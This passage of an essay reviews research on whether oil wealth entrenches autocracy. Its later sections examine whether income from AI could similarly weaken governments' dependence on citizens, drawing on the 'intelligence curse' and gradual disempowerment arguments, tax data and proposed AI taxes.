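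Prices rose at the same time. If a barrel cost 50 cents to produce and sold for $3, a government taking half the profit received $1.25 per barrel. If the price was $10 and the government took 98 per cent of the profit, it received $9.31. On this account, the rentier state that theorists described in the 1980s had existed in most oil countries for only about a decade.

Andersen and Ross compared how often autocracies became democratic before and after the change:

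| Oil income per person (2007 dollars) | Yearly chance of becoming democratic, 1940–1980 | Yearly chance, 1981–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or less | 1.67% | 3.70% |
| Above $100 | 1.74% | 1.56% |
| Above $500 | 1.90% | 0.74% |

Before 1980, oil made almost no difference to whether an autocracy became democratic. Afterwards, autocracies without significant oil democratized at more than twice the rate of oil producers. At the later rates, an autocracy without significant oil would have a 56 per cent chance of becoming democratic within 22 years, and an oil producer would have a 29 per cent chance. The yearly chance of democratizing fell slightly among oil producers as a whole and by more than half among the larger ones. But most of the difference arose because countries without significant oil became much more likely to democratize.

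These raw rates are not adjusted for income, region or the collapse of the Soviet bloc, so Andersen and Ross used Haber and Menaldo's data and controls. They kept the country fixed effects but let the effect of oil change after 1980. Even oil states whose oil income hardly varies can then provide evidence, because the test is whether countries with more oil fell behind the rest in democracy after 1980.

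In Andersen and Ross's preferred model, an extra $1,000 of oil income per person before 1980 raised a country's democracy score by 0.121 points over five years, on a scale of 0 to 100. After 1980, it lowered the score by 0.387 points. An increase of one standard deviation in oil income, or $2,618 per person, therefore lowered the score by about 1 point. When Andersen and Ross moved the dividing year from 1980 to 1984, the fall was 4.7 points.

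The estimated harm grows almost fivefold when the dividing line moves by four years, which needs explaining. Andersen and Ross point out that the transfer of rent took five or ten years and happened at different times in different countries, so no single year is right. But expropriations had peaked about a decade before 1984, and oil prices collapsed in 1986, when the estimated harm was near its greatest. They argue that the effect appeared late because oil money protected autocrats against a wave of democratization that came only in the 1980s and 1990s. This makes sense, since a ruler's defences matter most when somebody challenges him. However, they acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalization was responsible, because they lack reliable data on it. American policy also changed in January 1980, when President Jimmy Carter declared that the United States would use force to stop any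 outside power from gaining control of the Persian Gulf. American protection may have helped the monarchies there as much as oil money did.

The effect is also modest. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil accounts for at most 0.34 per cent of the changes in democracy within countries since 1945, and about 3 per cent among oil producers after 1984.

### Later tests, and what happens when the oil runs down

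Blanco, O'Connor and Nugent (2016), in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, retested the post-1980 result with another statistical method, which let the relationship between oil and democracy differ from one country to the next. Across 61 oil-producing countries from 1974 to 2008, they found that oil rent per person had no robust long-run effect on the Polity score, civil liberties or political rights. But their method needs scores that change, so they dropped nine countries from the Polity tests, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Libya. If oil works by keeping autocracies as they are, the Polity tests left out some of the countries where its effect has been strongest.

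Haber and Menaldo's study has a similar gap. According to Ross's review, Joseph Wright and colleagues found that a critical part of the study left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic. Wright and colleagues also confirmed the timing of oil's effect, finding that high oil wealth deterred transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979.

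Ross thinks researchers disagree partly because they ask different questions. A high level of oil wealth seems to help an autocracy survive, but a short-term rise in oil income has no consistent effect on its institutions. A ruler may need years of high revenue to build a reserve fund and a dependable system for handing out money. Governments with such funds can also keep spending when prices fall, which hides the effect of a bad year.

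Ross also argues that reverse causation should make an oil curse harder to find. Oil companies prefer well-governed countries, and rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries. If oil had no effect on politics, autocracies should produce less of it than democracies. This argument works well for studies that use oil production per person, but less well for his own 2001 study, which used oil exports as a share of GDP. Poor countries burn little of their own oil and have small economies, and both raise the export share.

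Researchers have also tested the theory by studying what happens when oil production declines. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose oil output per person had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. It measured democracy with an index from V-Dem, a research project that rates elections and political freedoms. Fifteen years after the peak, scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the trend among these oil producers. The rise was 13 points where output peaked after 1980, and smaller and not statistically significant where it peaked earlier.

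The intermediate steps also fit the theory. Government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of GDP over ten years, while protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. State violence did not increase, so governments were unwilling or unable to crush the protests.

This is some of the best evidence for a causal effect, because few people can predict the exact year output will peak. But the baseline makes the rise in democracy look larger than it was. Countries whose output peaked after 1980 had been growing steadily less democratic relative to countries with no oil. After the peak, that gap stopped widening but remained large.

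### The Arabian monarchies

Smith and Waldner accept that oil affects politics but doubt that it does so in the same way everywhere. They find that since the early 1980s, Latin America's oil producers have become democratic while those in the Middle East have stayed firmly autocratic. Most African producers made some progress toward democracy and then stalled or slipped back, while in Southeast Asia some producers became democracies and others remained dictatorships. Anar Ahmadov's statistical summary of 246 estimates from 29 earlier studies also found regional differences. The overall effect of oil on democracy was small and negative, but it was positive in Latin America and more strongly negative in the Middle East and North Africa.

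The political scientist Thad Dunning offers one explanation for how oil could support democracy in Latin America. He argues that in very unequal countries, the rich fear that a democratic majority will tax or seize their property. If oil revenue can pay for what voters want, the rich are less afraid and have less reason to back a coup. Where wealth is more equal, this benefit is small and oil mainly helps the ruler.

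Smith and Waldner argue that any political resource curse is overwhelmingly confined to the major oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that the small states on its eastern shore distort the statistics through survivorship bias, which arises when a sample contains only the cases that lasted. In the early twentieth century Arabia had many small rulers. In the 1920s, what became Saudi Arabia absorbed the emirate of Ha'il and the kingdom of the Hejaz, neither of which had an oil industry. Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar had British protection and later oil, and became independent states. Each country counts equally in the dataset, so Qatar has as much influence on the result as India. If Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar had also been absorbed, their people would probably still live under a monarchy, but the dataset would contain one oil-rich autocracy instead of four.

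After correcting for this bias, Smith and Waldner found no evidence of a curse, and some signs that oil had helped new democracies take root in some regions since the 1970s. They attribute the differences between regions mainly to the institutions and alliances of supporters that sustain each autocracy, neither of which is wholly a product of oil.

Their argument weakens any claim that the thesis holds worldwide. But the states they single out have some of the highest oil rents per citizen, so leaving them out removes cases where the thesis predicts the largest effect. Autocracy has also persisted in oil producers outside Arabia. In Ross's data for 1960 to 2008, no autocracy with more oil income per person than Mexico made a successful transition to democracy, and the countries that failed to do so included Russia, Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Malaysia.

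### Prolonging autocracy without toppling democracy

Many of these results make more sense if oil affects autocracies and democracies differently. Wiens, Poast and Clark argue in *The Political Resource Curse* that the theory describes how rulers avoid giving up power, and never implied that oil would destroy a working democracy. A ruler who already answers to voters and a parliament has less freedom to use oil money to escape that accountability.

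"The Political Resource Curse: An Empirical Re-evaluation" tested whether oil affects autocracies and democracies differently, using data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006. It estimated the chance that a country would be a democracy in a given year, rather than its democracy score, and allowed oil's effect to vary with whether the country had been a democracy the year before. Greater dependence on oil and other minerals made autocracies less likely to become democratic, and this effect accumulated over time. It had no appreciable effect on whether democracies survived. Estimating a single average effect for both groups would therefore understate oil's effect on autocracies.

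The finding about democracies is less secure. The data contain 72 changes from democracy to autocracy, compared with 121 in the other direction, and few of the democracies that fell were rich in oil. Some researchers have concluded that oil makes democracies more stable, others that it has no effect, and others that it helps rich democracies but endangers poor ones. Studies within Argentina, Brazil, India and the United States found that oil money or similar windfalls helped elected local politicians keep their posts, which is a kind of stability. But in Brazil the windfalls also attracted less educated candidates for mayor.

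Evidence from large oil discoveries supports the same conclusion. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* summarises a study that tracked 1,255 leaders in 158 countries between 1950 and 2010. The study found that giant oil discoveries reduced a leader's risk of losing power only where democracy was weak.

Norway is the usual example of a country that oil did not harm. In 1995 fuel exports made up 13.5 per cent of its GDP, slightly more than Iran's 12 per cent in 1983. But when companies struck oil in the Norwegian North Sea in 1969, Norway already had a working tax system, a constitution dating from 1814, governments answerable to parliament since 1884 and votes for women since 1913. Ministers could not spend the new revenue without parliament's approval, and voters could remove them if they spent it badly. The state later put much of the money into a savings fund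 and went on taxing Norwegians heavily.

Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and this matters more than the design of its oil fund. A dictator could copy the fund's rules and then ignore them, since nobody could vote him out. Norway was also already rich, equal and at peace, so it is unclear how much of its success was due to its institutions alone. Its case also cannot be used to test whether oil prolongs autocracy, since it was not an autocracy when it found oil. Venezuela's experience suggests that having elections first is not always enough to protect democracy.

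Guyana is a newer and harder test. ExxonMobil found oil off its coast in 2015, when the country was democratic but deeply divided between citizens of Indian and African descent. The government lost a confidence vote in 2018, delayed the election for more than a year, then refused for five months to accept defeat. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) argue from interviews, election records and budget data that oil did not cause these events. Much of this happened before the oil revenue arrived, and an earlier government had suspended parliament in 2014, before the discovery. They blame an electoral system that gives the winner nearly everything and parties with little commitment to democracy.

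The timing rules out oil revenue as the original cause, though politicians may have fought harder to keep office because they knew the revenue was coming. Guyana's budget more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and the governing party increased its majority in the 2025 election. If Ross is right that oil's effect comes from many years of high revenue, it is too early to know whether Guyana has avoided it.

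Researchers still disagree about whether a political resource curse exists. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, suggest that the field may be further from a consensus than it was a decade or more earlier. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also find no agreement, but they see substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilizes authoritarian rule. That narrower claim has held up best against criticism, although Smith and Waldner would limit even this effect to a few places.

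Some recent work treats oil as one way for a state to gain control of most of a country's resources, alongside others such as owning the factories and banks. CDDRL's *Resource Concentration and Authoritarianism* (2026) summarises a February 2026 Stanford seminar in which the political scientist Lucan Way discussed the effects of such control, with Russia as his main example. He argued that economic dependence on the state weakens the opposition, civil society and independent business.

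## Would income from AI work like income from oil?

Several writers on artificial intelligence have used the history of oil states to predict how governments and companies will treat people whose work they no longer need. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, made this comparison in *AI Risk and the Resource Curse*, a letter in his newsletter. He describes a ruler who hires foreign contractors to extract oil and spends the proceeds on security forces. Most of the population adds little to this ruler's income, so he has little reason to provide education, safety or civil rights. Ng fears a similar outcome if AI can one day do most work better and more cheaply than people, and only a few people have access to it. He worries mainly about rights such as free expression, privacy and protection from abuse by officials, and he thinks people in less democratic countries are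 most at risk.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine take the argument further in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in money through taxes and profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. A government that taxes wages gains from building a school, because educated workers earn more and pay more tax. A company offers parental leave because good staff might otherwise leave. Neither investment would pay once AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people. Companies would stop hiring, and governments would live on taxes from the companies that make or use AI. Parents might still want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to fund schools.

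Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than oil's. Oil runs out, which gives a government some reason to develop other industries, and an oil state still needs people to run its wells, army and ministries. AI will keep improving and might eventually do all of that work.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) use rentier states as one example in a broader argument. They think modern institutions serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because those institutions need people to run. They say states now need three things from citizens: tax revenue, people to staff the army and police, and people to write, interpret and enforce the law. AI could take over these roles without anyone planning it, since each government would be under pressure to automate before its rivals did. The point about taxes comes from rentier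 theory, but the other two go beyond it, because every oil state has still needed soldiers and judges.

### Who earns the rent

Beblawi set four conditions for a rentier state, and AI income best fits the condition that only a few people generate the rent. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI earn billions of dollars with only thousands of employees.

Critics of Drago and Laine doubt that AI income is a rent. The owner of an oilfield knows roughly what is in the ground, and it will still be there if he does nothing. But competitors are trying to build better or cheaper AI models, so the owner of a model must keep spending or lose his customers.

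The latest accounts of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, support the critics. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, but spent $17.5 billion. That spending included $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. The company has also committed to spending about $895 billion in the future, mostly on computing. Excluding the donation charges and share-based pay, it made an adjusted profit of 15 per cent of revenue, down from 19 per cent. By comparison, rent makes up 79 per cent of the price of a $70 barrel of oil that costs $15 to produce.

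However, some of what Anthropic spends may be rent earned by its suppliers. The company blamed its loss mainly on computing capacity bought under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity under its long-term ones. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, kept more than half its revenue as net profit in the year to January 2025. The rents from AI may therefore go mostly to the owners of scarce chips, electricity and land. If most AI companies quit the business, the rest could also start to earn large rents.

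Competition would not necessarily help ordinary people either. One of the critics who made this point thought the result might be worse than a rentier economy, because companies that had to spend everything on keeping up with rivals would have nothing left for people they didn't need.

Most AI income doesn't resemble external rent either. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers' use of tokens, the small pieces of data a model processes. Many of these customers are businesses that sell, directly or through other firms, to people who live on wages. If those people lost their incomes, the businesses would lose sales and buy less AI. In Luciani's terms, a government that taxed AI companies would still be a production state, dependent on its domestic economy.

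Drago and Laine reply that companies, governments and very rich people could eventually trade mainly with one another. The investor Marc Andreessen has argued that AI companies, like the carmaker Tesla, would want to sell to as many people as possible. Ng answers that Tesla sells cars only to people who earn enough to buy one. An economy without ordinary customers is possible in principle, but it would differ greatly from today's economy in the United States, where Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of GDP.

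AI income also goes first to private companies, as most oil rent did before governments nationalized the industry in the 1970s. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares today's AI companies with the foreign oil companies that once obtained exclusive rights to land in the Middle East. AI companies now sell governments "sovereign" data centres and language models that are supposed to make them more independent, but the paper suggests that these governments may become dependent on the companies in a similar way. It also notes that the oil companies needed something the host countries had, whereas AI companies offer to supply the resource themselves.

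A government could take over the oil wells on its territory, but one that pays to use foreign chips and models has much less to seize. Most countries are therefore more likely to pay AI rents abroad than to depend on them for income.

The United States is better placed, because many of the leading companies are based there. In August 2025 the chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the federal government 15 per cent of their revenue from certain chip sales to China. The same month, the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel. Both are tiny compared with federal tax revenue.

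The Gulf monarchies could come closer to Beblawi's definition. MGX, an investment company backed by Abu Dhabi's government, has bought shares in the AI companies OpenAI and xAI. Profits from such shares would come from abroad, go directly to the rulers and depend on the work of almost no citizens. This income would help an existing rentier state survive the decline of oil, a more modest prediction than Drago and Laine's.

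### How much governments still depend on workers

The governments of rich democracies are far from relying on AI income. In 2023, the latest year with final figures, personal income tax (23.7 per cent) and social security contributions (25.5 per cent) together supplied about 49 per cent of tax revenue in the average OECD country, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Taxes on company profits supplied 11.9 per cent.

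The 49 per cent somewhat overstates what governments raise from work, because people also pay income tax on pensions, dividends and other income. In all 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) separated these sources, employees' earnings were the largest source of income tax, and in 15 of them they supplied 60 to 80 per cent of it. Applying that range to the OECD average suggests that 40 to 44 per cent of all tax revenue comes from employment. Taxes on consumption supply another 31 per cent, and people pay much of that out of their wages.

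This dependence has not clearly weakened. Higher revenue from labour taxes helped raise the average tax take to a record 34.1 per cent of GDP in 2024. But employees' share of income tax fell in most of the 29 countries between 2011 and 2023, a slight shift the other way, according to the OECD (2025).

Drago and Laine suggest a test for whether the intelligence curse has begun, which is whether governments' revenue starts to look like Norway's or Saudi Arabia's. By their figures, Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia gets 75 per cent. Ireland is partway there. It gets 21.5 per cent of its tax revenue from company profits, and in recent years ten large corporate groups have paid more than half of that. Ireland is still a secure democracy, but it also still taxes its workers heavily.

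The position could change if AI replaced many workers. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, study how governments might then raise money. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper that proposes a tax on the use of AI, reproduce their formula for the most that taxes on labour could raise:

Maximum labour tax revenue/GDP = s/(1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of national income, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks as taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of national income, labour taxes could raise at most 46 per cent of GDP, and only with an average tax rate of 77 per cent. If workers' share falls to 30 per cent, the maximum is 26 per cent of GDP, less than the average OECD government now collects from all its taxes. If it falls to 10 per cent, the maximum is below 10 per cent of GDP.

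Korinek and Lockwood find that taxes on consumption might then become the main source of revenue. Governments would still depend on citizens who lived on their own savings or shares, because those citizens would have money to withhold. But if citizens lived on a government stipend and paid part of it back in sales tax, the government would only be collecting money it had paid out.

*AI and the Economy* (2026) is more optimistic, arguing that AI could enlarge the tax base and let governments provide more public services without raising tax rates. Governments may be able to afford more, but the rentier thesis concerns what they would have to do to stay in power, and a government can become richer while its citizens lose influence over it.

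### Democracies, soldiers and officials

The evidence on oil is fairly reassuring for established democracies. Oil's best-supported effect is to keep existing autocracies in place, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Drago and Laine themselves cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already relatively democratic did not. If AI income had the same effect, it would mainly help existing dictators stay in power.

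But Norway never stopped needing its people as taxpayers and workers. Its history shows that a democracy can cope with a large amount of extra money. No democracy's voters have ever lost their economic role, so we can learn little from Norway about what would happen if they did.

Much of the disagreement is about why democracies last. Some critics of Drago and Laine argue that voters could use elections to protect themselves, and that taking away an income people already have is harder than keeping poor people poor. Others are more pessimistic because they think mass democracy depends on the state's need for workers and soldiers.

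The treatment of pensioners is evidence for the first view. Most no longer work, and many receive more from the state than they pay in taxes, yet politicians are reluctant to cut their pensions. But workers also have reasons to protect pensions, because many have retired parents and most expect to retire one day. If most people had no work, they would not have a large working population on their side.

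AI could aid repression more than oil does. The Shah of Iran fell, despite his weapons, once oil workers and soldiers stopped cooperating. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this need for cooperation restrains governments. A government cannot do too much harm to the population it recruits soldiers and police from, and those recruits can refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would weaken both restraints. Courts and government offices also depend on people using their own judgement, and AI might replace many of them or make the law too complicated for ordinary people to understand.

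Bahrain offers a partial precedent for using machines as security forces. Its monarchy has long recruited foreigners, including many Pakistanis, into its security forces. In 2011 these forces put down mass protests with help from Saudi troops and Emirati police. The foreign recruits were probably easier to use against the crowds because they had few ties to the protesters, and machines would have no ties to them at all.

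A ruler who relied on machines would still depend on the people who supplied chips, electricity and software. But they might be few enough to buy off, and many might live abroad. The evidence on oil has little bearing on this part of the argument, which depends on whether AI can do the work of an army and a police force.

### Material welfare and political rights

People who compare AI with oil often combine the fear that people will be poor with the fear that they will be powerless. Irwin and colleagues, for example, call Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman rentier states and write that "most of their citizens live in abject poverty".

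Income data do not support this for Saudi Arabia or Oman. In 2024 GDP per person was about $35,000 in Saudi Arabia and $20,000 in Oman, and the World Bank classes both as high-income countries. Many of their poorest residents are migrant workers rather than citizens. The statement is closer to the truth for Venezuela, where household surveys have found most people living in poverty.

Average income can be misleading, so health data are a useful check. The World Bank also once classed Equatorial Guinea as high-income while most of its people were poor. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births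 in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109.

States with similar amounts of rent thus had very different living conditions. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers provide welfare when they face a credible threat of revolt. This fits Oman, where Sultan Qaboos took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the southern province of Dhofar. Omanis gained hospitals and schools but still had no power to remove their ruler.

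Drago and Laine doubt that fear of revolt would protect people in an autocracy with advanced AI. The ruler would still have no economic reason to invest in them, and he could return to repression once the danger had passed. With AI surveillance and armed drones, he might never face a serious revolt. On this view, people without political rights could live well for a long time but could not ensure that this continued.

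Other writers also expect AI to separate people's welfare from their power. In *AI economy terminates as petrostate?*, a blog post about San Francisco house prices, Greenspun (2026) suggests that an economy run entirely by AI would resemble Kuwait, whose rulers house and feed their citizens. *The AI curse* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, is more pessimistic about such an arrangement. It argues that workers have bargaining power because they can withhold their work, and that a society living on stipends could "preserve consumption while hollowing out citizenship".

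### Proposed remedies

Ng's remedy is to make AI tools cheaper and train as many people as possible to use them, so that people can keep doing valuable work and understand AI well enough to govern it. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine propose a longer programme, which they sum up as "avert", "diffuse" and "democratize".

The first part is about preventing disasters that AI might cause or help people cause. Drago and Laine's proposals include screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring wastewater for new diseases and using AI to make software more secure. They want to prevent disasters partly because frightened governments might respond by putting all advanced AI under the control of a single authority, which they see as the most likely route to the intelligence curse.

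They also want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and to spread control of it widely. They accept that AI will eventually outperform people at more and more tasks, so they hope to use the time gained to give many people a share in owning and directing AI. Finally, they want to strengthen democratic institutions and bring them closer to the people they serve. Some sympathetic readers found it hard to think of any technology that would keep people economically useful for long. Employers will also choose AI that replaces workers if it costs less than AI that assists workers.

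Taxing AI is a more conventional approach, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says US lawmakers are already discussing it in concrete terms. Irwin and colleagues propose a "token tax", a surcharge on the use of AI models. If a customer's tokens cost $1 and the tax rate is 10 per cent, the AI company pays the government 10 cents. The cloud company that runs the model would check the number of tokens from the outside. If that failed, it would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort it would carry out an audit with access to the model's inner workings. Governments would collect the tax where people use AI, so countries without AI companies would also receive revenue.

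The tax would apply only to final consumption, to avoid discouraging investment. An insurance company that replaced its claims staff with an AI model would therefore seem to owe nothing for using it. This weakens one of the main arguments for taxing automation, which is that current tax systems favour machines over workers.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce the tax before they lose their reasons to look after citizens. The tax could pay for welfare, but a government that relied on it would depend on income from AI, which is the situation they fear. Kulveit and colleagues raise the same problem with redistribution in general. If most people depend on payments from the state, they lose economic influence over the government, and the government gains influence over them. The tax would not necessarily make people watch the government more closely either, since many might never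 notice it in the price of an AI service.
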